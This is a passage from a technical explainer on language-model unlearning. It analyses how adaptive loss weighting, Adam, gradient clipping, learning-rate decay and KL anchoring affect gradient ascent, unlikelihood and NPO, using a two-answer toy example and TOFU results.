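Here μ sets how quickly λ responds. λ grows while the loss is below the target and shrinks once the loss is above it. When λ reaches zero, the method skips the forget update. Adam can eventually undo a gradual reduction in gradient scale, but it can't rescale a skipped update. On TOFU, adding this rule to a baseline with two AdamW optimizers improved utility at every forget-set size.

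Losing information about gradient size can even help. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) compared optimizers for language-model unlearning and found that later changes to the model's weights were often less likely to reverse the forgetting when the optimizer was simpler, such as one that stores updates at low precision or estimates gradients from loss values alone.

### Clipping, decay and anchors

Gradient-norm clipping scales down a batch's whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. This weakens large updates without changing each token's share of them. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) treats clipping as equivalent to a lower learning rate. With plain gradient descent and a limit of 0.1, gradient ascent in the two-answer example would drift a tenth as fast at low probability, but it would never stop. Adam cancels clipping that shrinks every gradient by the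 same factor. Clipping only rare spikes is more useful with Adam because it keeps them out of the long memory. However, if a large forget gradient triggers the limit, clipping also shrinks the retain gradient in the same batch.

Learning-rate decay shortens each step after Adam has rescaled the gradient, so Adam can't undo the decay. But the decay depends on elapsed training time, not on the model's confidence. Suppose the learning rate in the two-answer example falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 150 time units of plain gradient descent. Gradient ascent would leave the wrong answer at 96%, while unlikelihood would lower it to 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate during the first epoch and then reduced it linearly for both gradient ascent and NPO, so the schedule doesn't explain why the two methods differed.

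In the two-answer example, a KL penalty for leaving the reference model, with coefficient λ, pulls the wrong answer's logit z back up with a strength of

λ × p (1 − p) × (4.6 − z)

The pull is zero at the start, grows as the model moves away, and fades as p approaches zero, so it doesn't limit gradient ascent well. If λ is below about 0.38, the penalty can't stop gradient ascent at any probability. If λ is larger, it stops gradient ascent while the wrong answer's probability is still above 73%. The gradients of unlikelihood and NPO fade along with the pull, so both methods have a balance point. With λ at 0.1, unlikelihood settles at a probability of 0.4%, and NPO with β = 1 settles at about two in ten million. Adam changes how quickly a model approaches these points but not where they are, because the gradients there add up to zero.
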